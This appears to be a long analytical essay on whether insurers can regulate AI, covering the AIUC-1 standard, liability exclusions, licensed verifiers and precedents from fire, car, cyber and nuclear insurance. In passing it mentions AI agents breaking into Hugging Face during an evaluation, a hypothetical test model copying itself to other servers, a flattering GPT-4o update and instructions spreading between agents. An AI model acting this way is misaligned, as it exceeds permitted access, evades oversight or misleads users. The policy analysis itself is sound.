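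*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) found that multifactor authentication (MFA) made Microsoft business accounts much more secure, and that a dedicated app worked better than text messages. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which makes such an app. MFA probably protects a whole company less than it protects a single account, because an attacker can look for an account without MFA or get in another way.

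Neither study measures the effect of insurers' demands. That would require comparing companies whose insurers required MFA with similar companies whose insurers did not, because many companies would have adopted MFA anyway after seeing what ransomware did to others.

Loss ratios cannot replace that comparison, because they can fall simply when premiums rise. Trout shows that they returned to earlier levels after jumping in 2020 and 2021. Suppose an insurer collects $100 million and pays $70 million in claims. If it doubles its premiums and attackers do as much damage the next year, its loss ratio falls from 70% to 35%. Trout also reports that premiums have since fallen, which would suggest that claims per policy fell if cover stayed the same. But insurers had limited what they would pay for, and could turn away the weakest applicants.

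The cause of the jump is also disputed. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved employees onto poorly protected home systems, and treats the losses more as a failure to foresee a pandemic than as a failure to price cyber risk. The pandemic can't explain losses in 2019, when Schwarcz and Wolff say the wave began.

### Rivals and attackers

Competition helps to explain why insurers waited. When cover was cheap and plentiful, an insurer that insisted on MFA could lose the client to one that didn't. Woods and Böhme, in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, blame insurers' failure to encourage prevention on an oversupply of insurance and ignorance of which precautions work. Merrill's backers had less of this problem, since fire insurers pooled their data and often charged agreed rates. Cyber insurers mostly kept their data to themselves. In 2021, about two decades after the market began,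 several large ones finally formed a company, CyberAcuView, to combine it.

Insurers also pay for too little of the damage to gain much from preventing it. In an average breach, insured companies recover only 28% of their losses, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. At that rate, a precaution that prevented $100,000 of losses would save the insurer $28,000.

A better-organised market would still have had to deal with attackers who, unlike fire, adapt to precautions. Criminals weakened ordinary MFA by learning to trick people into approving fake logins. TechIntelPro reports a later Marsh McLennan finding that MFA designed to resist such tricks reduces the likelihood of a breach by a further 9%. Precautions can also move an attack elsewhere. Trout points out that a fireproof house protects the house next door, whereas a company that secures its network may send criminals to a less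 careful company. An insurer that covers only the first company would count that as a success, because its own client avoided the attack.

UL and IIHS therefore seem to be
products of favourable conditions rather than typical results of insurance. Those conditions included hazards that changed little from year to year and insurers willing to share costs and data. In 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, President Biden signed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to the government, which would then collect some of the data it had once expected from insurers.

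## AI standards, exclusions and proposals from the insurance industry

Cyber insurers sold policies for about two decades before they began to agree on which precautions to require. In the AI market, a standard tied to insurance appeared much earlier. The startup AIUC published its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025, when most businesses that used AI relied on policies that did not mention AI. AIUC insures only companies that meet the standard. Many large insurers have instead asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from policies they already sell.

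### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 applies to AI agents, which plan and take actions, such as issuing a refund or changing a database, with little human supervision. It covers companies that build agents into their products or use them at work, but not the developers of the underlying models. Its requirements, called controls, number about 50 and fall into six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. The copy published by LatticeFlow AI, a vendor of AI assessment tools, lists 12 safety controls. One requires a company to define which outputs would be harmful, false or out of scope for its agent.

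An applicant has to supply three kinds of evidence, according to Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with one of AIUC's founders. Testers run thousands of simulated attacks to try to make the agent misbehave, reviewers look for safeguards in its code, and auditors examine the company's policies. Outside firms carry out the audits, including BSI, which checks governance, policies and operational controls. The company repeats the technical tests every quarter and the audit every year.

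AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, because agents change quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the blueprint for AI insurance that AIUC and others published in July 2026, estimates that the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in a year. A company that tested its agent only once a year could be relying on results for a much less capable system.

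Certification depends on both how well the agent performs and whether the company has safeguards. The blueprint compares testing the agent's performance to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether it has brakes. The agent has to reach certain benchmark scores, which the blueprint's comparison of AI standards doesn't specify.

The scores matter because even a perfect result leaves room for error. An agent that invents 0.3% of its answers has about a 5% chance of answering 1,000 test questions without inventing anything, so a perfect score can't rule out that error rate. If the test questions are typical of what customers ask, an agent with a perfect score that handles a million questions a month could be giving up to 3,000 invented answers.

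### The hallucination control

Air Canada's chatbot made up a refund policy in 2022, and the airline had to honour it. The case cost the airline only 812 Canadian dollars, but AI standards have to deal with such hallucinations, in which an AI system presents something false as fact.

AIUC-1 has a control for this, D001. To meet it, an airline might add a filter that checks each answer against its real refund policy before the customer sees it, and show the customer a link to that policy. An outside tester would then measure how often the agent still made things up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares this control with three alternatives:

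| Standard | Treatment of hallucinations | Testing | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A dedicated control that names safeguards | The agent must reach set scores in outside tests | Quarterly |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | A general control on checking outputs | Required, with no set scores | Unknown |
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | Named as a risk, with suggested safeguards | Recommended, with no set scores | Every few years |
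| ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization | Not mentioned | Required, with no set scores | Probably every five years |

ISO 42001 requires a company to define and document how it will check its AI systems, but leaves the details to the company. An airline that never considered that its AI might invent refunds could follow its own process and still miss the problem. The airline would have learned of the risk from NIST's framework, but that framework is voluntary guidance and nobody certifies companies against it.

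AIUC-1 is therefore the most useful of the four to an underwriter who wants to know whether a particular chatbot makes things up. ISO 42001 suits a much wider range of systems, including ones that recommend films or score loans, and a company can comply with it without learning new rules every few months. The blueprint acknowledges that AIUC-1 is more rigid and burdensome, and "something of a moving target".

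### Who stands behind the certificate

Intercom, which sells customer service software, says it was one of the first companies to earn the certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named AIUC policyholder in February 2026. AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per customer, and Zeno.FM links that insurance to the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

Other organisations have made the certificate easier to use. The Cloud Security Alliance, which has its own AI standard, lets companies in its public registry display AIUC-1's mark beside their listing. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) announced that the company's compliance software now supports AIUC-1. Neither organisation is an insurer, and it is unclear whether any insurer outside AIUC's programme offers better terms to certified companies. By contrast, many insurers' organisations endorsed UL's early lists.

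According to Zeno.FM's summary of the episode, insurance gives the tester a stake in the result. UL's council members had such a stake because their companies paid for fires. AIUC's stake depends on how much of each claim it pays itself and how much the insurers behind it pay. The audit firms have less at stake, since they earn a fee and don't pay claims.

AIUC's staff and consultants also wrote much of the literature that favours this approach, including several works cited above. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists 37 authors, four of whom work for AIUC, including the lead author, Cristian Trout. The blueprint discloses this conflict of interest. Its other authors reviewed the comparison of standards for fairness but took no position on AIUC-1's merits. They include employees of the insurers QBE and Generali and of Anthropic and OpenAI, but those companies did not endorse the blueprint.

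CSIS is independent of AIUC, but its paper on AI insurance received funding from Fathom, a non-profit that developed one of the policies the paper recommends. A Fathom employee also co-wrote the blueprint. The two papers agree on a good deal, but they are not independent assessments because both have ties to Fathom.

### The exclusions available since January 2026

The Insurance Services Office, owned by the data company Verisk, drafts standard policy wording for American insurers. It is unrelated to the body that publishes ISO 42001. The Office published exclusions for generative AI in July 2025, and insurers could attach them to policies from January 2026.

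The exclusions apply to commercial general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims by people they injure or whose property they damage. It also covers "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes the three main forms. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

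| Form | What it removes if the harm arises from generative AI | A claim it might exclude |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A shop's chatbot gives dangerous advice about mixing cleaning products |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under cover for products and completed work | A heater catches fire because of an AI-written manual |

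The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses, so they apply in much the same way to a program that drafts emails and an AI agent that moves money. In July 2026 Verisk confirmed that it was also drafting exclusions specifically for AI agents.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley drafted one for three other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors and professionals from lawsuits. It removes cover for any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Dubose and Van Houten (2026), in *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, quote similar wording that also excludes the cost of defending a claim. They worry that a company might have to pay its own lawyers to disprove a false allegation that it had used AI. They represent policyholders against insurers, but their concern follows directly from the wording.

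### How far the exclusions have spread

CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that have filed for AI exclusions, most using the standard forms. They include Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and AIG. State regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to a report by The Information summarised in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most.

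Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state records through July 2026 and found a larger number of filings, 4,078, of which 2,369 were already in force, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. An insurer files separately in each state, so this count doesn't mean that thousands of insurers have acted. Sixty groups that each filed once in 49 states and the District of Columbia would produce 3,000 filings.

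The filings also do not show how many customers have lost cover. Rosanes's *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026) gives the same count of 2,369 filings, although its headline refers to policies. A filing in force allows an insurer to add the exclusion to a policy but does not require it to. AIG, for instance, said it had no plans to use the exclusion it had filed. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them.

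*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November the exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked whether theirs had one. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". He called for a more nuanced approach.

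Lam defends exclusions by arguing that they keep the rest of a policy available when an underwriter worried about AI might otherwise refuse to insure the customer at all. Competition may limit the use of exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that aggressive exclusions could make a policy less attractive, now that nearly every business uses AI. She still expected insurers to adopt them rapidly.

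Policies without an exclusion can also be unclear. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a review with input from about 700 corporate security chiefs advised security chiefs to check how their policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, a policy may not cover what an agent does on its own. CSIS and the blueprint recommend that insurers state whether each policy covers AI. Lloyd's imposed a similar requirement for cyber risks from 2019.

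### Regulating by withdrawal

In its September 2026 paper, CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI use in the United States, and that they are regulating "by withdrawal". Businesses often refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, so for many companies an activity that nobody will insure is close to forbidden. With earlier technologies, insurers eventually offered cover to customers who took certain precautions. An exclusion applies regardless of precautions, so a company that tests its agent every week loses the same cover as one that has never tested it.

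CSIS contrasts this with China, where four government bodies issued guidelines in March 2026 to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies. In the United States, it argues, AI cover shrank through many separate filings, each reasonable from the insurer's point of view, without anyone deciding that it should.

The argument is right that an exclusion gives a company no guidance on how to be safer, but it leaves out moral hazard. A company that loses cover has more reason to prevent accidents because it must pay for them itself. This incentive works best for large companies that could pay a claim. A small company with $2 million in assets that causes $20 million of harm can lose only the $2 million, and its victims go without the rest. Withdrawing cover is therefore most harmful where small companies use AI in ways that could seriously injure someone.

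CSIS also exaggerates when it describes uninsurable activities as effectively prohibited. CSIS itself notes that OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover for AI risks, far less than the claims against it, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds, yet both companies kept operating. A small supplier whose customers insist on proof of insurance has much less freedom to operate without cover.

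CSIS reproduces a table that sets 14 kinds of AI risk against eight kinds of business insurance and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That total is weaker evidence of insurers' retreat than CSIS suggests, because nobody expects all eight kinds of policy to cover the same loss. If each risk had full cover under exactly one kind of policy, 98 combinations would still be marked as excluded. The useful finding is that some risks have no cover under any of the eight kinds of policy, which the total doesn't show.

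Some insurers do offer the bargain that CSIS wants. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees with the customer on a target accuracy or error rate and pays if the system does worse. Armilla, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, offers up to $25 million of cover for failures such as hallucinations. Beazley's underwriters ask about a customer's AI governance before offering cover. The market for these products is still small compared with general liability insurance.

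### The proposal for a new IIHS

The exclusions protect each insurer but don't make agents safer. To improve safety, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that insurers and reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) create a research body like IIHS to study failures that could affect many agents at once.

The blueprint does not ask the new body to grade agents as IIHS grades cars. It wants research on how agents behave together, and shared technical protections such as these:

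- "Circuit breakers" would slow down or isolate groups of agents that began to behave abnormally, as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash.
- Firewalls would stop malicious instructions from spreading between companies' agents.
- Rerouting systems would move work to another AI provider when one failed.
- Identity checks would let a company know whose agent it was dealing with, and help investigators afterwards.

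The blueprint estimates that no more than fifty people worldwide study failures among multiple AI agents full-time, so a modest budget could make a noticeable difference. For example, a 0.1% levy on global cyber insurance premiums would raise about $16 million a year.

No insurer appears to have committed money to the body. Some people who work for insurers support the proposal, but it does not yet have an association like those that founded IIHS, ready to collect dues from competing companies. Reinsurers may be the best candidates to start such an association, because a large reinsurer shares in the losses of many insurers, so it would keep more of the benefit.

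The blueprint also proposes a shared database of AI incidents, as does CSIS. CSIS expects companies to be more willing to report AI failures than cyberattacks, because news that a system invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. That is true of hallucinations, but a report on how someone tricked an agent into sending money could help other thieves. The fear of lawsuits that kept cyber investigators from writing reports would also remain. For severe incidents, both papers recommend that governments require disclosure.

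In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggested that such records include the source of the failure, the harm, and the control that prevented or limited the loss. Recording the control would be especially valuable, because cyber insurers went for years without learning which precautions worked.

### How a private AI standard could become binding

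UL's mark gained force through insurers, shops, building codes and federal rules. A standard such as AIUC-1 could spread in similar ways, some of which do not require a new law.

Insurers can make the standard a condition of cover, as AIUC does. If the company loses its certificate or lied to get it, the insurer may be able to refuse a claim. The condition could also come from public law. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, QBE will cover fines under the European Union's AI Act if the customer can show that it follows the Act's governance rules.

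Buyers can also demand a certificate before they sign a contract. Large companies already send suppliers long security questionnaires. Zeno.FM reports that AIUC-1's audit report, about 100 pages long, replaces roughly 70% of that exchange with buyers, though the figure comes from people who sell the audit. A supplier that saved weeks on every sale would have a reason to get certified even if it never bought AIUC's insurance. The blueprint suggests that governments also recognise private standards in their own purchasing, which would give the standards public backing without making them compulsory for everyone.

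Courts could use a standard to decide whether a company took reasonable care. American judges often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. Suppose a filter costs $20,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 2%. It prevents an average of $30,000 in losses a year, which is more than it costs, so a company that went without it was probably careless, whether or not it had a certificate. A certificate would rarely settle the case, but the test records behind it could show what the company knew and did, which could hurt a company that knew about a fault and did nothing.

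The blueprint predicts that American courts will look to NIST's framework before ISO 42001. In cybersecurity cases, those courts have usually relied on NIST guidance, apparently because it is free and comes from a government agency, and have rarely mentioned the equivalent ISO standard. AIUC has matched its controls to NIST's framework, which should help a certified company argue that it followed accepted practice.

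A legislature could go further and give certified companies a defence against lawsuits. That would make certification much more valuable, but it would also make a bad standard more harmful. If the law named a standard that companies could satisfy with paperwork alone, they could escape liability without making their agents any safer.

### Licensed verifiers

Several legislatures have considered giving legal force to independent verification organisations instead of to a named standard. These organisations are private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. The government decides which harms to check for, and the verifier works out the technical tests. A verifier could use AIUC-1 for this but would not have to.

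CSIS gives the status of these proposals as of August and September 2026:

| Place | Status | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | Signed into law on 2 June 2026 | License up to five verifiers in a pilot from July 2027; a passed check counts as evidence in civil lawsuits |
| Virginia | Ordered a study in April 2026 | Examine the idea |
| Ohio, House Bill 628 | In committee in early August | Presume that a verified company is not liable for the harms the check covered |
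| California, Senate Bill 813 | Under consideration | License certifiers and protect certified systems from some liability |
| Congress, Great American AI Act | Discussion draft released on 4 June 2026 | Require the largest AI developers to hire a licensed verifier |

Only Connecticut has enacted the model, and companies there can choose whether to take part. The University of Connecticut will evaluate the pilot and recommend whether to make it permanent. The much stricter federal draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to undergo a check every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. For three years, it would also override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

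Ohio's bill offers companies the most protection. To overcome the presumption, an injured person would need clear and convincing evidence that the company committed intentional misconduct, misled the verifier about something important, or hid a serious risk it discovered later. A customer who lost money because a company carelessly set up a verified agent could lose a case that he would win today.

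Insurers would gain from such a law even if it prevented no accidents, because fewer injured people could make successful claims, so their support would be weak evidence that the law improved safety.

### Who would be writing the rules

CSIS acknowledges that the insurers who would set these standards are unelected. State insurance regulators do not solve this problem, because they mainly check that insurers can pay claims and treat customers fairly, and do not usually tell insurers which risks to cover or which precautions to require.

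Frequent revision makes an AI standard harder to adopt into law than a wiring code. A state that adopts the National Electrical Code can read the edition before voting on it. If a state adopted a fixed version of AIUC-1, AIUC would replace that version within about three months. If it adopted whatever version was current, a private company could change the state's legal requirements four times a year. Licensing a verifier avoids writing a particular standard into law, but the verifier would still choose the tests.

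CSIS suggests that California's insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to lower premiums or restore cover for companies with verified systems. Because the commissioner is elected, voters could hold them responsible for that decision, though not for the contents of the standard.

Weil objects to letting AI developers choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, securities issuers could shop among credit rating agencies for the grade they wanted, and he expects the same to happen with AI. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that under the Connecticut and Ohio measures their staff could not work for the companies they check or own shares in them.

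Those rules would remove some conflicts of interest, but not the one Weil describes. A verifier whose staff own no shares in a developer still needs the developer's fees, and in Connecticut a company could choose among as many as five verifiers. The state would have to notice that one of them was too lenient and be willing to take away its licence.

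## What AI shares with wiring and cars, and what it does not

UL and IIHS became influential without a government licence, partly because of what they tested. A factory made the same switch for years, a fire in one town did not start fires in others, and few manufacturers could ignore a bad result. The table compares these conditions with those for cyber insurance and AI agents, using AIUC-1 as the example AI standard.

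| | UL in its early decades | IIHS | Cyber insurance | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays for testing | Manufacturers, in a laboratory that insurers built | Auto insurers | Insurers, out of premiums | Companies that want a certificate |
| Whom the tester examines | Makers of equipment | Carmakers | Policyholders | Companies that build or use agents, but not developers of the underlying models |
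| What the verdict does | Admits a product to a list that insurers, shops and officials use | Lets buyers compare cars | Affects one company's cover | Gives access to AIUC's insurance and reassures customers |
| When losses appear | At once for fires, after decades for asbestos | At once | Often late, with the cause unrecorded | From minutes to years |
| How stable the product is | Unchanged for years | Redesigned every few years | Updated constantly, while attackers adapt | Task length doubles about every four months |
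| Whether losses are correlated | Within a neighbourhood | Rarely | Yes, through shared software | Yes, through a few model providers |
| Who can refuse the test | Makers willing to lose customers | Nobody, since IIHS buys the cars | Clients who can find a less demanding insurer | Most companies, and large developers most easily |

Like electrical wiring in the 1890s, AI agents are spreading through many trades at once, and most buyers can't judge how safe they are. Insurers already carry the risk, as they did when electric light arrived in buildings they covered. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026 lay in policies that did not mention AI.

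Buyers who want an expert opinion on an AI system face a confusing market. By some estimates, the United Kingdom alone has more than 500 firms that sell checks on AI systems, and few if any are certified by the national accreditation service. The NBFU solved a small version of this problem when it concentrated acetylene testing in Chicago. A tester that everyone trusted would be at least as useful for AI. It is less clear whether insurers could build one that kept up with the technology and that developers could not ignore.

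### Tests that age in months

IIHS took 16 months to go from its first results on weak passenger sides to a rating for them, which was quick by its standards. The arc-fault interrupter took at least six years to go from UL's investigation to a binding rule. If the length of task that AI agents can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will reach 16 times its starting value in 16 months. AIUC-1's quarterly revisions suit agents better, but at that rate task length would still grow by nearly 70% between revisions.

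These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because task length measures ability, not danger. A test that measures results can also stay useful as the product changes. IIHS ran its first frontal crash test for 27 years before making it harder, because a weak cabin crumpled against the barrier regardless of its design. Similarly, a test of whether an agent stops when its owner tells it to should outlast a rule requiring a particular filter.

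However, a test covers only the abilities its writers expected. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Someone writing a standard for customer service agents a few months earlier would have had no reason to include a test for that.

The speed of AI development also has an advantage for testers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the cycle of developing a product, deploying it and learning from its use at about eight months for AI agents and ten years for cars. IIHS had to wait years for enough crashes to show whether drivers of good-rated cars died less often. A body that tested agents could find out within a year whether a safeguard worked, if companies reported their failures. Without that information, it would have the same problem as cyber insurers,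 who rarely saw an investigator's report.

Failures that nobody notices will be harder to report. A fire caused by a faulty lamp is obvious, but a faulty agent may appear to work normally while giving plausible wrong answers. An insurer may not learn of the losses until a lawsuit months or years later, after the company has replaced the agent.

Old claims are therefore a poor guide to current risk. AIUC compared an index of public AI incidents with an index of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Each year, incidents roughly doubled while use grew about 4.5 times, so incidents per use fell by about 80% in two years. An insurer that set its 2025 price per use from the 2023 rate would have overestimated incident frequency fivefold. It might still have charged too little, because the largest claims were growing. Air Canada paid very little over the refund policy its chatbot invented, whereas a Minnesota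 solar company is now suing Google over false statements in AI search results that allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions. AIUC concedes that its data are too noisy for firm conclusions, but they illustrate why an insurer can't simply wait for records to accumulate as HLDI did.

### Who can do without insurance

If a fire insurer refused to cover a building, a single fire could ruin its owner. Insurers have no such power over the companies that build the largest AI models. OpenAI's reported cover of at most $300 million is small compared with the claims against it. If an insurer threatened to cancel that cover unless OpenAI changed its safety tests, the company would lose little by refusing.

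Trout estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of liability cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a judgment of that size without insurance, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. They can also insure themselves through a captive, a subsidiary that covers only its parent. A captive satisfies many legal requirements to carry insurance, but it is unlikely to refuse cover to its parent.

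Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not pay $20 billion. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might be able to raise the money from investors. Such estimates go out of date quickly. Trout's December 2025 article puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $2 billion. In November 2026, Fortune reported that the company had taken in $17 billion in the third quarter alone, though it made an operating loss.

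Insurers have much more influence over the smaller companies that deploy AI, because these companies often need insurance to win large customers. There are also many of them, so an insurer can refuse one without losing much business. AIUC-1 is aimed at this part of the market, where the comparison with UL works best.

But a deployer controls only part of the risk. It can filter an agent's answers or limit what the agent may do, but it usually can't retrain the model. It is in a similar position to a householder who bought a lamp but didn't design the wiring.

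Insurers could try to influence developers by charging deployers less to insure agents built on safer models, much as IIHS influences carmakers through car buyers. That would work only if deployers had a real choice of models. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, so an insurer could favour one of them but could hardly exclude all three.

An AI tester would also have less freedom than IIHS, which can test cars without the carmaker's permission. The tester could buy access to a released model, but would need the developer's permission to examine one still in the laboratory, where accidents can start. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time, according to the evaluator METR.

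### One fault, thousands of claims

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that it pays more than $20 million in a given year is less than 0.2%, so a modest reserve is enough.

If all 1,000 companies use the same model and every failure comes from a fault in it, the insurer's average payout is still $10 million a year. But it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. If it collects $15 million a year in premiums, it would need more than 66 years of premiums to cover that $1 billion. Losses that hit many policyholders at once from a single cause are called correlated losses, and they are the main reason insurers keep AI policy limits low.

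*Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies several ways this could happen:

- A model provider could change its product for everyone at once. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, then withdrew the update about a week later because the model had become excessively flattering, sometimes reinforcing users' delusions.
- A widely used tool could contain a flaw. Security researchers found one that could expose customer data through any agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce platform.
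- A malicious instruction could spread from agent to agent like a computer virus. Researchers have demonstrated this, but it has not yet caused a major loss.
- A court could decide that a common practice was negligent, which would expose thousands of policyholders to the same claim.

AI agents could also trigger harmful behavior in one another, as automated trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Some precautions are already common. Many developers keep a second provider's model ready in case the first fails, and providers fix most known flaws quickly.

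Testing products one at a time does little to detect the danger that many will fail at once. If every lamp in a city meets UL's standard, the city is safer by about the sum of the improvements to each lamp. But a thousand agents could each pass AIUC-1 and still fail at the same time because they share a model. The blueprint's proposed research body therefore has good reason to study groups of agents instead of grading them individually, even though IIHS, which inspired it, rates cars individually.

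Private insurers can also pay only a limited amount. The blueprint predicts that they will offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing up to about $50 billion, and almost none above that. The faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024, which cost the American economy tens of billions of dollars, falls near the top of that range. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $150 billion in today's money. Insurers then withdrew terrorism cover so abruptly that construction projects stopped and airlines grounded aircraft until governments intervened. An AI disaster on that scale could cause similar secondary damage if insurers suddenly excluded AI from every policy.

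### Customers and outsiders

In Trout's framework, whether buying insurance makes a company more careful depends on how far the company's existing incentives fall short and how much of that shortfall the insurer can and will correct. Trout classifies accidents by size and by whether they harm the company's customers (product accidents) or outsiders (non-product accidents).

| | Harm to customers | Harm to outsiders |
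|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows bad advice from an AI model | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Rare, with losses above $100 million | A coding agent adds a bug that shuts down a widely used platform | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits major cybercrimes |

Trout expects insurers to make the most difference to large accidents that harm outsiders. A company that keeps hurting its customers loses sales, so it has a reason to improve even without insurance. Developers work hard to reduce hallucinations, for example, because a reliable model sells better. Outsiders can't apply that pressure because they aren't customers. A company racing its competitors can also always put off preparing for a disaster that has never happened.

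Other pressures make this worse. Basic safety research is expensive up front, and competitors can use the results. An accident at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, so each is tempted to rely on the others' caution. Start-up founders also tend to be unusually optimistic. In 2024 Trout treated developers' inability to pay for a disaster as a central problem. By 2025 Trout thought these pressures mattered more, because the richest developers could pay but still had too little reason to prepare.

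UL and IIHS dealt mainly with product accidents. A faulty lamp usually burned its buyer's property, and a frontal crash rating measures how well a car protects the people inside. The rating affects what people buy because they want to protect themselves and their families. If a laboratory graded AI models on how likely they were to help a stranger make a biological weapon, most buyers would have little personal reason to pay more for a model with a better grade. Insurer-funded ratings are therefore promising for failures that hurt the buyer, such as a company's chatbot offering refunds that the company's policy doesn't allow, but they are probably the wrong model for the largest AI risks.

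The framework may be too pessimistic about product accidents. IIHS's record on them is among the best evidence that insurers can save lives. Trout treats it as an exception, possible because three large insurers with 80% of the market could coordinate more easily than millions of drivers. But three associations representing more than 500 companies founded IIHS, so insurers managed to cooperate even though it was harder than Trout suggests.

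American malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began pooling old claims to find out what was killing patients under anaesthetic. Insurers gave discounts of 15% to 25% to doctors who adopted the resulting practices. Deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s, though some of that improvement would surely have happened anyway. In Trout's scheme, these patients count as the doctors' customers.

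The evidence that insurers do well with catastrophes is also weaker than it appears. Trout relies mostly on theory, and cites environmental research in which insurance reduced major pollution accidents but had weak or even harmful effects on frequent small ones. Part of that research concerns fuel storage tanks, and the leaks that Michigan avoided would have cost about $133,000 each, far below Trout's threshold of $100 million. The tank research is better evidence that insurers can reduce ordinary accidents that harm outsiders.

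Trout works for AIUC, but says the company did not fund the research. Trout finds little case for making companies insure against ordinary AI accidents, because buyers and sellers of such policies are already finding each other. AIUC covers these accidents, so this conclusion does not help its business.

### How nuclear operators came to police one another

Nuclear power is a closer match for AI accidents that could harm large numbers of outsiders. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of insurance companies, does much of what supporters of regulation by insurance would want: it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums according to what its inspectors find. ANI provided liability cover to the operator of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but a reactor there still partly melted in 1979. Nobody knows how many other accidents ANI had prevented by then.

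Other operators quickly realised that the public would blame all of them for the next accident. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants, grade them and share lessons. They also formed a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their own plants. Operators must join INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and NEIL uses INPO's inspections when it sets premiums. Serious incidents have since declined sharply, although federal regulation also became stricter after 1979.

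INPO relies mostly on peer pressure, but when one utility ignored its warnings, INPO shared them with the utility's board and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The utility's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

Nuclear insurers were also surprisingly good at estimating a risk for which they had few records. They expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government report of the time gave an estimate of once in every 20,000. In a country with 100 reactors, that would mean an incident every four years at the insurers' rate, or every 200 years at the report's. A later study found the insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude.

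Trout proposed a similar system for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). It would make developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophes under three rules borrowed from nuclear law. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. It would be exclusive, so only the developer would pay and insurers would not have to set aside money for the same accident under several companies' policies. It would also be capped, because premiums for unlimited liability would be unaffordable. Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would not make developers noticeably more careful, though it might make them do less.

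The nuclear precedent has weaknesses. Most American utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to rivals. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and might give away valuable secrets by opening their laboratories to one another. INPO also had support from a federal regulator that could revoke a plant's licence.

Shared reputation can encourage secrecy as well as safety. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and the case began to reveal poor practices at both companies. Other nuclear operators pressed for a settlement, and the case ended abruptly. A mutual insurer owned by AI developers would likewise have reason both to improve its members' safety and to keep their failures out of court.

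### Trout's mandate

AI developers are unlikely to form such a body voluntarily before a disaster, since nuclear operators did not. Trout therefore proposes that governments require the few developers of the most advanced models to each carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. The policies would have to cover attacks with biological or chemical weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure, which insurers normally exclude. Developers could not buy this insurance from companies they own, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength.

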